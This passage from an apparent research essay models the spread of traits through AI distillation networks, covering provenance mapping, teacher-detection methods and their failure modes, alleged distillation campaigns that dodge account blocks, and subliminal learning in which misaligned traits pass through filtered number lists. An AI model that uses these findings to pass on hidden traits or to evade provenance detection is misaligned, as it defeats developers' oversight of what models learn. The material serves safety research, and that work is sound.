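*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) gives an idea of how much a map of weights leaves out. It examines four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. In the paper's system, ModSleuth, an AI agent reads official reports, dataset descriptions and code, notes every model or dataset that contributed to the release, and then repeats the search for each contributor. A language model checked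 the links against the cited evidence.

The search confirmed 1,654 links upstream of the four releases. Only 28 ran through weights. Another 350 ran through operations on training data, such as writing, rewriting or filtering it, and most of these involved a model. A map showing only the links through weights would therefore miss more than nine-tenths of the 378 links in these two groups. The other 1,276 links mainly recorded which datasets went into training, or which models and datasets the developers used for evaluation.

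A few model families account for many of the links. Adhikesaven and colleagues counted direct contributions to training across everything they had traced:

| Model family | Models and datasets it contributed to | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 167 | 552 |
| Llama (Meta) | 157 | 264 |
| DeepSeek | 81 | 162 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 65 | 125 |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was the individual model used most often to write, transform, filter or judge data, with 70 uses, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 43. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct each had between 32 and 36. These counts come from tracing four releases whose developers document their work openly, and there seems to be no comparable count for public synthetic datasets as a whole. The counts make it likely that a few teachers dominate open development. They can't be used to work out any one model's out-degree, the number of students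 that learned from it, because one release can use the same model many times.

Some of the links were hard to find even in these well-documented cases. The main text of the DR Tulu paper says that OpenAI models generated the training data, but an appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, another Ai2 system, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. SmolLM3 is linked to Llama-3-70B-Instruct through the filtering of its training data. Llama rated web pages for educational value, developers trained a classifier on the ratings, and the classifier selected pages for a dataset used to train SmolLM3. None of Llama's own text needed to reach SmolLM3, but such a link may still matter, given the evidence that traits can pass from a teacher that only scores a student's text.

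Nearly a quarter of the links that ModSleuth found appeared only in training code. Adhikesaven and colleagues first spent many hours tracing links by hand without producing a reasonably complete graph for even one model. They describe their ModSleuth graph as a lower bound. Which links are missing also matters for targeting. Degree and betweenness can remain useful when half the nodes are hidden at random, but the gaps in this graph are probably concentrated around closed models, which may be among the most important teachers.

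Between 75 and 82 per cent of each release's links led to models or datasets from outside the developer's organization. A developer who wants to remove a harmful trait at its source will therefore often need another organization to act.

### Documented teachers and students

Researchers who study how to identify teachers need students whose teachers they already know. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collect several such cases. The table adds some that ModSleuth found.

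| Teacher | Student | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint of DeepSeek-R1, with DeepSeek-V3 | Six Qwen and Llama models | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1 | s1.1-32B | Rawat and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and others | X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B | Rawat and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | OLMo 2 | Jang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Dream-7B, instruction-tuned version | Jang and colleagues |
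| Two Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Nemotron 3 Super | Adhikesaven and colleagues |

The last row continues a chain, because its teacher is one of the six students in the first row. Microsoft's Orca and Phi models are earlier examples of distillation. Orca learned from explanations that GPT-4 wrote, and the Phi project made synthetic textbook-style data a central part of training.

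Many models have also been built from the weights of two of DeepSeek's six students, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-weight versions. Jang and colleagues studied twelve of these models, which came from various groups. Ten of the twelve received only reward-based or self-play training, with no new text from R1. These ten started from weights that DeepSeek's training text had already changed, although they are not students of DeepSeek's models. Estimating how far a trait can spread therefore requires tracking both which models trained on another model's text and which started from another model's weights.

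### Disputed links

Companies seldom admit to training on a competitor's outputs, especially when the competitor's terms forbid it. Much of what the public knows about such links comes from accusations.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) contains the broadest accusation. In this advisory, the three US agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that DeepSeek used such material to train R1 and V3. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports that the advisory also lists the US models that each company targeted.

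American companies have made similar claims. Anthropic first accused three labs of large-scale distillation, and by October 2026 it had attributed campaigns against Claude to seven labs based in China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling US models in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory as groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had also defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. The US agencies call distillation legitimate in general but object to unauthorized access and the scale of the extraction.

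Traits spread the same way whether or not the practice was lawful. If the allegations are true, the Qwen and DeepSeek models that many open projects use as teachers were themselves trained partly on the outputs of a few closed American models. But even an accurate count of exchanges would not show how much of the text was used to train each model. As EconoTimes points out, the disclosures also do not measure how important distillation is across China's AI industry.

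### Inferring hidden links

Rawat and colleagues look for a teacher by comparing a student with an earlier version of itself, called the reference, which ideally has not learned from any of the candidate teachers. Each candidate answers the same set of public questions. For each answer y to a question x, they calculate

score = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y),

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token under the reference R or the student S. A lower ℓ means that the model finds the text more probable. If ℓ is 1.2 under the reference and 0.9 under the student, the score is 0.3, so training has made that answer more probable. The candidate with the highest average score is the likely teacher.

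The subtraction is necessary because some candidates write text to which almost any model assigns a high probability. Without a reference, probability identified the teacher for 29 per cent of the students taught by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and for none of those taught by the other two teachers.

To test the method, Rawat and colleagues distilled small models from three known teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also ranked R1 first among ten candidate teachers for s1.1-32B and DeepSeek's six distilled models. In one set of experiments, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

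R1 was identified as the teacher of DeepSeek's six models, but they learned from an earlier checkpoint, so the result is slightly less exact than it looks. R1 was a reasonable answer because it was the closest available candidate, but the test could not show which version was the teacher. That matters if a company has aligned only one of the versions.

It is harder to tell whether the true teacher is among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues counted it as present only if the top candidate led the runner-up by a minimum margin. For their own students, this gave the right answer in 83 per cent of cases when they had calibrated the margin on other students of the same teachers, but in only 61 per cent when the teacher was absent from the calibration.

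The method also depends heavily on seeing the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they failed to identify it as the teacher of any of the seven public models. This is a serious limitation for closed models that hide their reasoning. An unsuitable reference model can also make the method fail. When GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher and the students were built from an instruction-tuned Llama model, switching to a reference without instruction tuning cut accuracy from 100 per cent to zero.

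SCOUT, a method from Jang and colleagues, works without a reference or access to probabilities. It replaces the words in each answer with grammatical categories and counts sequences of three to five categories. This captures habits of phrasing such as Llama-3.3's numbered step headings and Qwen3-8B's frequent "let me". SCOUT discards patterns that all the candidates use about equally often, then measures how close the student is to each candidate. It also corrects for some candidates being generally more similar to other models.

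SCOUT attributed all twelve later descendants of the R1 distillations to R1, on both mathematical and conversational questions. It did not attribute the two original Qwen models to R1. On mathematical questions, the reference-based method did equally well with the original Qwen models as references, but it identified only three of the twelve descendants when the reference had already learned from R1's text. On conversational questions, it identified at most four, even with the right reference.

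Jang and colleagues also tested SCOUT on two groups of 19 newly distilled students. It detected the teacher for 18 students in the mathematical group and 15 in the conversational group. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, it never identified another model as the teacher. But it was much less reliable at identifying the exact teacher when the candidates included the teacher's close relatives. Further fine-tuning can also make an earlier teacher undetectable, so a negative result does not show that a model never learned from a given candidate.

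Provenance tracing estimates how much of a student's output comes from a known teacher. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability of each sentence a distilled model writes under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. They attribute a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original student does, and to the original student if the reverse is true. When those two probabilities are close, they distinguish sentences that distillation made more probable from sentences whose probability it left largely unchanged.

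In the models Liu and colleagues examined, sentences from the teacher and sentences that distillation had boosted together made up more than 70 per cent of the output on average. The method has no accuracy figure comparable to those for teacher identification, because there is no independent record of where a sentence came from. It can help estimate the strength of a known link but is poorly suited to discovering one.

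Students with several teachers remain a problem for all three methods. Rawat and colleagues designed their tests for a single teacher. Liu and colleagues examined LIMO-v2, which had several, by repeating the analysis with different teachers. This cannot identify the source of a sentence to which two teachers assign equal probability. Jang and colleagues found that instruction tuning had moved Dream-7B closer to both of its documented teachers, but they knew in advance which two to look for.

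It is also hard to tell from similarity whether a link between models is direct or indirect. Rawat and colleagues found signs that R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1 or from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, and that the later QwQ-32B had learned from R1. They treat these results as preliminary. (One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research.) Suppose a new model resembles both o1 and R1. If o1 influenced it only through R1, aligning R1 before the new model's training could block a harmful trait, but if the developers trained it directly on o1's outputs, the trait could still reach it from o1.

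### When links change

Even an accurate map can go out of date once someone acts on it. A company can block customers it suspects of distillation, but the US agencies say the Chinese companies use automated systems to switch routes when this happens. These routes include cloud providers, resellers that hide information about the user, and a grey market of proxies. Blocking an account may therefore slow distillation without stopping it.

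A company can also hide its model's reasoning and show only the final answer. This gives would-be students less to learn from, but makes a link harder to detect with the reference-based method.

Developers sometimes change teachers. Meta's Llama 3 licence prohibits using the model's outputs to improve most other language models. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Ai2 had rebuilt three data recipes for Olmo 3 with Qwen models, which have more permissive terms. Two of the recipes had originally used Llama to rewrite mathematical text and code. When Ai2 reused a dataset partly written by Llama models, it kept only reasoning examples that DeepSeek and Qwen had produced without Llama. The restriction thus led Ai2 to change Olmo 3's teacher, and the same basic recipe still worked.

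There seems to be no documented case of developers abandoning a teacher because its owner had aligned it, but the Ai2 example makes this plausible if alignment makes a model less useful or adds restrictions. Suppose ten models are due to learn from a teacher with a harmful trait, and aligning it leads four of their developers to switch to another teacher that still has the trait. At most six students then benefit, rather than the ten shown on the original map. An aligned teacher could also attract new students if developers value its better behaviour, and the map would then understate the benefit.

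## One-way links, partial alignment, and blocking harm versus spreading good behaviour

Distillation links run in only one direction, unlike most human contacts. This changes what it means for a model to be well connected, and it can cause some targeting rules to miss the most important teachers.

### Teachers, students and the epidemic threshold

On a contact network, a person's chances of catching a disease and of passing it on both depend on their number of contacts. In a distillation network, a model's chances of acquiring a harmful trait depend on its in-degree (how many teachers it has), while its chances of passing the trait on depend on its out-degree (how many students it has). A model can have many teachers and few students, or the reverse.

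To see how the two combine, follow a trait along a randomly chosen arrow. The probability of arriving at a particular model is proportional to its in-degree, just as it is proportional to degree on a contact network. From there, the trait can pass to each of the model's students. Write k_in and k_out for the two degrees and ⟨k⟩ for their mean, which is the same for both because every arrow leaves one model and arrives at another. On average, ⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩ students lie beyond the end of a random arrow. The trait keeps spreading if the spreading rate times this number is above 1, which gives the threshold

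λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k_in k_out⟩.

Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give this formula for both SIR and SIS epidemics. It assumes that the degrees of linked nodes are unrelated and that the network is otherwise wired at random. If each node's in-degree equals its out-degree, the formula becomes ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, the threshold for two-way links.

Suppose that ten models in a network of 1,000 have 104 teachers and 104 students each, and the other 990 have 4 of each. This is another form of the earlier population with ten hubs, and the threshold is again about 0.04. In a second network, ten models have 104 students but only 4 teachers, ten others have 104 teachers but only 4 students, and the remaining 980 have 4 of each. Models in both networks have an average of 5 teachers and 5 students. But the average product of a model's number of teachers and number of students falls from 124 in the first network to 24 in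 the second, so the threshold rises to about 0.21, slightly higher than the 0.2 for a network in which every model has 5 of each. Hubs therefore lower the threshold only if the same models have both many teachers and many students.

Müller and Metz (2025), in *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks*, reached a similar result for very large networks, using an approximation that ignores correlations between the states of neighbouring nodes. If nodes' in-degrees and out-degrees are independent, the threshold is 1/⟨k⟩ for any degree distribution, including a power law. In a power-law network with two-way links, the threshold would vanish. But Müller and Metz found that the threshold depends strongly on how much infection rates vary from link to link. Those rates probably vary a great deal in distillation, since one student may see a few thousand of a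 teacher's answers and another millions.

How far a trait spreads also depends on where it starts. According to Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, a large outbreak has to start either in the network's core, where every node can reach every other, or upstream of it. An outbreak that starts elsewhere usually stays small, however high the spreading rate.

### Targeting by in-degree, out-degree or both

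In *Two novel immunization strategies for epidemic control in directed scale-free networks*, Shi, Jia and colleagues (2018) compared three ways of using degree to choose which nodes to immunize. They simulated SIS epidemics on a directed scale-free network of 1,000 nodes and immunized 12 per cent of them under each rule.

| Nodes immunized | Epidemic threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| High in-degree | 0.29 |
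| High out-degree | 0.40 |
| High in-degree and high out-degree | 0.60 |

These numbers are weak evidence. The paper uses the same symbol for in-degree in its equations and for out-degree in its text, so the labels on the two middle results may be swapped. The simulation made every infected node equally infectious, however many outgoing links it had. Out-degree should therefore have made no difference, and the paper's own formula implies that no rule could have beaten choosing the nodes with the highest in-degree. Shi and colleagues also give the network a mean out-degree of 3 and a mean in-degree of 5, but the two means must be equal.

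There is better support for choosing models that are high in both in a formula from Tanimoto (2011), in *Epidemic spreading with immunization rate on complex networks*. If every node in a target set T becomes completely immune, the threshold rises to

λc = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k_in k_out⟩ − ⟨k_in k_out⟩_T),

where the subtracted term is the part of the mean product that comes from nodes in T. For a fixed number of treatments, the best targets are therefore the models for which teachers times students is largest. A model with 25 teachers and 25 students (a product of 625) comes before one with 4 teachers and 104 students (416). If in-degree and out-degree are independent and have the same distribution, choosing by either one alone raises the threshold equally.

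Alibaba's Qwen models may rank high by this measure. They were the most common teachers in the releases that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced, and US agencies allege that Alibaba collected large amounts of text from several American models.

### Why a network of versions has no loops

An infection can persist in a network only if it can return to nodes that have recovered. Among models, that depends on whether each node represents a single version or a series of versions.

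Scientific papers cite only earlier papers, so no chain of citations leads back to where it began. *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (2009) explains the lack of loops in citation networks by this ordering in time. Released versions of models are ordered in the same way. Developers can train a version only on text that already exists, and changing its weights after release creates a new version, so every chain of teachers and students runs forward in time.

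Loops appear only when the successive versions of a model line, such as Qwen, share one node. For example, if Rawat and colleagues' preliminary results are right, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's later QwQ-32B form a chain when each model has its own node, but a loop when each company's model line is one node. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) found that this sort of mutual training can introduce models to concepts missing from their original data, but can also make their performance on shared tasks more alike.

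In the SIS model, a harmful trait cannot persist in a fixed set of versions. Suppose developers can remove the trait from a model, but the model can catch it again from any teacher that still has it. Models without teachers cannot catch it again, so once they have all lost it, the models that learn only from them can lose it for good too, then those models' students, and so on down the network. The trait eventually disappears at any spreading rate, so there is no endemic state and no epidemic threshold.

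Matrix algebra leads to the same conclusion. Let A be a matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if model j taught model i, and 0 otherwise. A common approximation puts the SIS threshold at 1/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) notes that the exact threshold cannot be lower than this, even if links are one-way. If the models are numbered in order of release, all the 1s lie below the diagonal of A. Every eigenvalue of such a matrix is zero, so no finite spreading rate can reach the threshold.

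The formula ⟨k⟩/⟨k_in k_out⟩ would still give a finite threshold for the same network, because it assumes random wiring, which creates loops. In *Looplessness in networks is linked to trophic coherence*, Johnson and Jones (2015) show that this error can be large. They derived the formula's reciprocal as the expected largest eigenvalue of a randomly wired directed network, but found that loops become rare and the eigenvalue shrinks when the nodes fall into neat levels, like plants, herbivores and carnivores in a food web. Across 62 real networks, the largest eigenvalue averaged 0.22 in the 36 for which their theory predicted few loops and 6.1 in the other 26.

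A trait that cannot persist in a network can still do a great deal of damage as it spreads. *From neurons to epidemics* (Klaise and Johnson, 2016) simulated infections on networks of 1,000 nodes, starting with only the 50 nodes that had no incoming links. Infected nodes recovered after one step, and a node's chance of infection depended on the fraction of its incoming neighbours that were infected. In neatly layered networks, the infection reached every node and then died out. In less orderly networks, it either died out early or persisted, depending on how many infected neighbours a node typically needed to catch it.

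A released model keeps an unwanted trait until someone retrains or withdraws it, and people use it in the meantime. Developers also keep adding new versions, and if each generation passes the trait to the next, it can outlast every model that originally had it.

Among versions, the sensible aim is to reduce the total harm downstream, since there is no threshold to stay below. That harm depends on how many later models the trait would reach, how strongly it would affect them and how widely people would use them. Counting a model's direct students is not enough, because those students may teach others. A model with ten students that teach nobody can affect ten others, while a model with two students can affect 42 if each of the two teaches 20 models of its own.

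Aligning a teacher does not affect students that have already finished training, so records of past links are useful mainly for predicting which models developers will use as teachers next. A teacher with a thousand past students and no future ones has no priority as a source of training data, although aligning it might still benefit its own users.

The threshold still matters for model lines because a company can remove a trait from one version and bring it back in the next by using a bad teacher. A trait could therefore circulate among several companies' lines indefinitely. Aligning the lines that both learn from many others and teach many others would do the most to prevent this.

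### Source models and betweenness

A model with no teachers (a source model) has no arrows leading into it, so no path between other models can pass through it. Its betweenness is therefore always zero, however many students it has.

If a source model has 50 students, and each of them has one student of its own, then each of the 50 has a betweenness of 1 because it is on the path from the source to its own student. The source has a betweenness of 0 because it is not between any other models. A rule based on betweenness alone would start with one of the 50 and would not choose the source while any of them still had a positive score. But if the source has a harmful trait, aligning it before the others train could protect all 100 models downstream, while aligning one of its students could protect only that student and the one below it.

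Multiplying the number of teachers by the number of students has the same flaw, since the product is zero for a source. A score of zero makes sense if the aim is to stop a trait from persisting, because a source is never part of a loop and removing it cannot break one. But a source can be the best target for reducing total harm.

Missing records make the problem worse, because a map may show a closed model as a source even if it has several teachers. If a map recorded GPT-4's many contributions to other models but none of its own teachers, GPT-4's betweenness would be zero. One remedy is to count a model's descendants as well as the paths through it.

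Betweenness is more useful if nobody can align the source, for instance because another company owns it. The best model to align may then be one that many paths from the source pass through, such as a distilled copy that other developers use to write training data.

### Asking students or asking teachers

Acquaintance immunization also has two versions in a distillation network. Someone can pick a random student and ask which models taught it, or pick a random teacher and ask which models it taught. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, worked out the difference for social media, where posts travel from an account to its followers as training text travels from teacher to student. In the terms of distillation, the model at the teaching end of a random arrow has an average of

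⟨k⟩ + Var(k_out)/⟨k⟩ students and ⟨k⟩ + Cov(k_in, k_out)/⟨k⟩ teachers.

Because the variance is never negative, following arrows back from students leads to models with more students than average. These models also have more teachers than average only if in-degree and out-degree are positively correlated. Following arrows forward leads to models with many teachers, which have many students only under the same condition.

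In the network whose ten teaching hubs and ten learning hubs are different models, consider a random arrow from teacher to student. On average, the teacher has about 25 students, while the student has about 25 teachers but only 4.8 students of its own. To limit what teachers pass on, it is therefore better to pick students and align their teachers.

Asking the developers of student models is probably also easier, because they generally know which models generated their training data, whereas a teacher's owner may not know who collected its outputs. The methods for inferring hidden links also work from a student back to its teacher. But a developer that broke a competitor's terms has a reason to leave that competitor out of its answer.

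Picking a random student and then one of its teachers differs slightly from picking a random arrow, and with one-way links the difference can matter. A student with many teachers is no more likely to be picked than a student with one, so each of its teachers is less likely to be nominated through it. If the most popular teachers mostly teach students that have many other teachers, the advantage over random selection shrinks and can even reverse.

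The same mathematics implies that a trait can be rare among models but common among teachers. Alipourfard and colleagues found a similar effect on Twitter, where 3.1 per cent of users in their sample had used the hashtag #ferguson, but on average 12.1 per cent of the accounts a user followed had used it. The ten teaching hubs are 1 per cent of the models in their network, but about 21 per cent of the arrows start from them. If all ten had a harmful trait and no other model did, testing a random sample of models would greatly understate how often students learn from a model that has it.

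### Partial alignment

So far, alignment has worked like a perfect vaccine. Tanimoto's formula allows for a weaker vaccine. If immunization has an effectiveness α between 0 and 1, the threshold becomes

λc = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k_in k_out⟩ − α⟨k_in k_out⟩_T).

Tanimoto derives this both for a vaccine that works perfectly but reaches only a share α of the targeted nodes and for one that reaches all of them but reduces their infection rate by only a share α. The threshold is the same in both cases, for SIR and SIS alike.

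Treating every node multiplies the original threshold by 1/(1 − α), and no choice of targets can raise it further. With α = 0.9, the threshold can rise at most tenfold. In an infinitely large scale-free network where the same nodes tend to be hubs in both directions, the original threshold is zero, so partial treatment leaves it at zero. This is because the hubs' contribution to the mean product is infinite, and it remains infinite after a 90 per cent reduction.

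With α = 1, however, the threshold stays above zero. Suppose every node with more than M incoming or more than M outgoing links becomes fully immune. The product of incoming and outgoing links for each remaining node is then at most M², so the threshold is at least ⟨k⟩/M². Tanimoto concludes that targeted immunization works in scale-free networks only if every targeted node becomes fully immune.

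That conclusion is too strong for a finite network. In the network of 1,000 models with ten hubs in both directions, treating only the hubs raises the threshold as follows:

| Effectiveness of treatment (α) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.32 |

Treatment that is 90 per cent effective achieves more than half of the possible increase. However, with a spreading rate of 0.25, the trait can still persist if α is 0.9, but not if it is 1. The remaining imperfection matters more when the hubs are larger.

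Treated nodes may also still pass on the disease. *Vaccination with partial transmission and social distancing on contact networks* (2021) shows that more people then need the vaccine, and calculates how many under random vaccination. Suppose vaccinating 60 per cent would be enough if vaccinated people transmitted nothing. If they transmit a quarter as readily as others, the figure rises to 60/0.75 = 80 per cent. If they transmit half as readily, it rises to 120 per cent, so even vaccinating everyone would not be enough.

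Current alignment methods can leave models in either position. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples can make it misbehave broadly, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests three ways to prevent or reverse this: mixing in other data, training the model further afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it without being asked. The treated models misbehaved less frequently than untreated ones and often passed standard tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues resembling the harmful examples. The experiments were small and artificial, but they suggest that a developer could measure a teacher's α as 1 when it is actually lower. The teacher might then still pass on the trait if the prompts used to generate training data contained the cues.

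An aligned model can also become misaligned again. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) reports that methods for making models resistant to harmful retraining can fail when the retraining differs from what the methods' designers simulated.

Imperfect alignment can be a serious obstacle if the aim is to keep a trait from persisting among model lines, because a small remaining weakness in the largest hubs can determine whether the trait persists. Among versions, there is no such threshold. Making a teacher 90 per cent less likely to pass on a trait prevents roughly 90 per cent of the harm that passing it on would have caused, at least if the teacher's students have no other source of the trait.

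### Blocking harm and spreading good behaviour

Vaccination only prevents disease, but an aligned teacher might both block harmful behaviour and pass good behaviour to its students. Network researchers have different names for the nodes that best serve each aim. Superblockers are the nodes whose removal best limits spread, and superspreaders are the nodes from which something spreads furthest.

Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, tested whether superblockers and superspreaders are the same nodes in 51 real networks. The networks had between 32 and 9,875 nodes and included social networks, power grids and food webs. To find superblockers, they used two algorithms designed to break up a network by removing as few nodes as possible. To find superspreaders, they simulated a process in which each newly activated node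 gets one chance to activate each neighbour, which succeeds with probability p.

The two sets overlapped little. The superblockers were often worse starting points for spread than the same number of randomly chosen nodes, and choosing the nodes with the most links generally worked better. These results held at the critical value of p, above which large outbreaks become possible, and at half and twice that value.

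The best spreaders also depended on p: they were similar at half the critical value and at the critical value, but very different at twice the critical value. A likely reason is that at low p a seed mostly reaches its immediate neighbours, so the best seeds have many neighbours. At high p, one seed in the core already reaches most of what another seed there would reach, so further seeds add more reach if they are placed elsewhere. If some kinds of good behaviour pass to students more easily than others, the best teachers to align may therefore depend on the behaviour.

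Betweenness and the product of in-degree and out-degree are rules for blocking harm. Out-degree is better for spreading good behaviour, and so is tracing links from students to their teachers, which finds models with high out-degree. Both of these methods also block harm that originates in the teachers they select. Tracing links from teachers to their students finds the models most exposed to other models' traits, but these may have few students to influence.

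For spreading, one can also use a greedy algorithm that chooses seeds one at a time, always adding the one that increases the expected spread most. Finding the best set of seeds is computationally hard, but Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos proved in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* that the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best set's spread.

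The guarantee relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a new seed adds no more to a large set of seeds than to a smaller set within it. The process that Radicchi and Castellano simulated has this property. If the links that will work are chosen at random in advance, each seed reaches a fixed set of nodes, and a new seed adds only those that no earlier seed reaches.

Suppose the best set has n seeds. Adding all of them to the seeds already chosen would close the gap to the best possible spread. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close at least 1/n of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the gap, and n steps leave at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is below 1/e, or about 37 per cent. With five seeds, the greedy method is guaranteed to reach about 67 per cent of the best possible spread.

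The guarantee can fail if a student adopts good behaviour only when most of its teachers show it, because two teachers together may then pass on behaviour that neither could alone. The guarantee also requires good estimates of how far behaviour spreads from each set of teachers, which take a map of the network and some knowledge of how strongly traits transfer.

Blocking harm is harder than spreading good behaviour. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Minimizing the Influence of Misinformation via Vertex Blocking* that choosing which nodes to block, given where the spread starts, is computationally hard even to approximate. One difficulty is that blocking does not always have diminishing returns. Suppose that a harmful source that nobody can align teaches four models, and that every student of a harmful teacher acquires the trait. Models A and B both teach the same 100 students, while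 C and D each teach five students that have no other teacher. Aligning A alone protects only A, because its students still learn from B. Aligning C protects six models, so a greedy rule that can align two models would choose C and D and protect 12, whereas aligning A and B would protect 102.

That calculation assumes that an aligned A only stops passing on harm. If it also passes on good behaviour, it might protect some of the 100 students even while B remains harmful. *Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model* (2011) analyses the related problem of choosing where to start a good influence that competes with a harmful one. The greedy algorithm regains its 63 per cent guarantee in this model because, in any random outcome, harm can reach a node by only one route, so the difficulty with A and B does not arise. Distillation may not work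 this way, since a student can learn from several teachers at once.

There is some evidence that good behaviour can overcome harmful traits. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, aligned teachers brought misaligned students nearly back to the alignment of the original base models, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. The paper suggests that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain this asymmetry, so it might not hold for models without such training. The more strongly good behaviour transfers, the stronger the case for aligning teachers that will have many students before aligning models that mainly connect one part of the network to another.

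## How a trait passes from one teacher to one student

A student can acquire anywhere from almost nothing to more than half of its teacher's trait, and an arrow in a distillation network does not show how much.

Some traits pass because the training text displays them. A student trained on flattering answers learns to flatter, but a developer who reads those answers can notice the flattery and delete them. In subliminal learning, nothing in the text points to the trait, so it is harder to prevent. Most experiments with one teacher and one student are about subliminal learning.

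### The experiment with number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which Nature published in April 2026. Their main experiment goes as follows:

1. Give a copy of a model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). The prompt might say that the model loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
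2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
5. Train a control student in the same way on lists from a copy that never had the trait.
6. Ask both students questions that don't mention the trait, such as what their favourite animal is.

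When the trait was a preference for owls, students named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Cloud and colleagues also found that traits passed through computer code and written reasoning, and from misaligned teachers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar experiment in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, using number lists from a teacher with a malicious system prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on the lists, 29.55 per cent of the student's valid answers were misaligned.

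Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider favourite animals and trees simplistic traits and call for research on how more complex traits pass from teacher to student.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the animal experiment on models that anyone can download in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (September 2026). They collected 30,000 answers from each teacher and trained students on 10,000 that passed the filter. Traits passed from teacher to student, but very unevenly. Control students built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of answers, while students whose teacher had a prompt favouring Trump did so in about 78 per cent. Yet students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did.

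Transfer also depended on the model and the task. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost none. Lists of chess moves passed on less of the trait than lists of numbers. Transfer was stronger when the teacher wrote one-digit numbers instead of three-digit ones, although Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal.

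### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights, θ₀. A small change to those weights, Δ_T, gave the teacher its trait. The matrix J describes how much the model's outputs on the training inputs change when each weight changes, so the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about JΔ_T.

The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If training minimizes half the squared difference between the outputs, and η is the size of the step, the student's weights change by

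Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T.

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖².

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. It moves partly along that change unless JΔ_T is zero, which means the teacher's outputs on these inputs match the original model's. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small step that made the trait stronger, the student's step makes it stronger too. The argument holds even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait.

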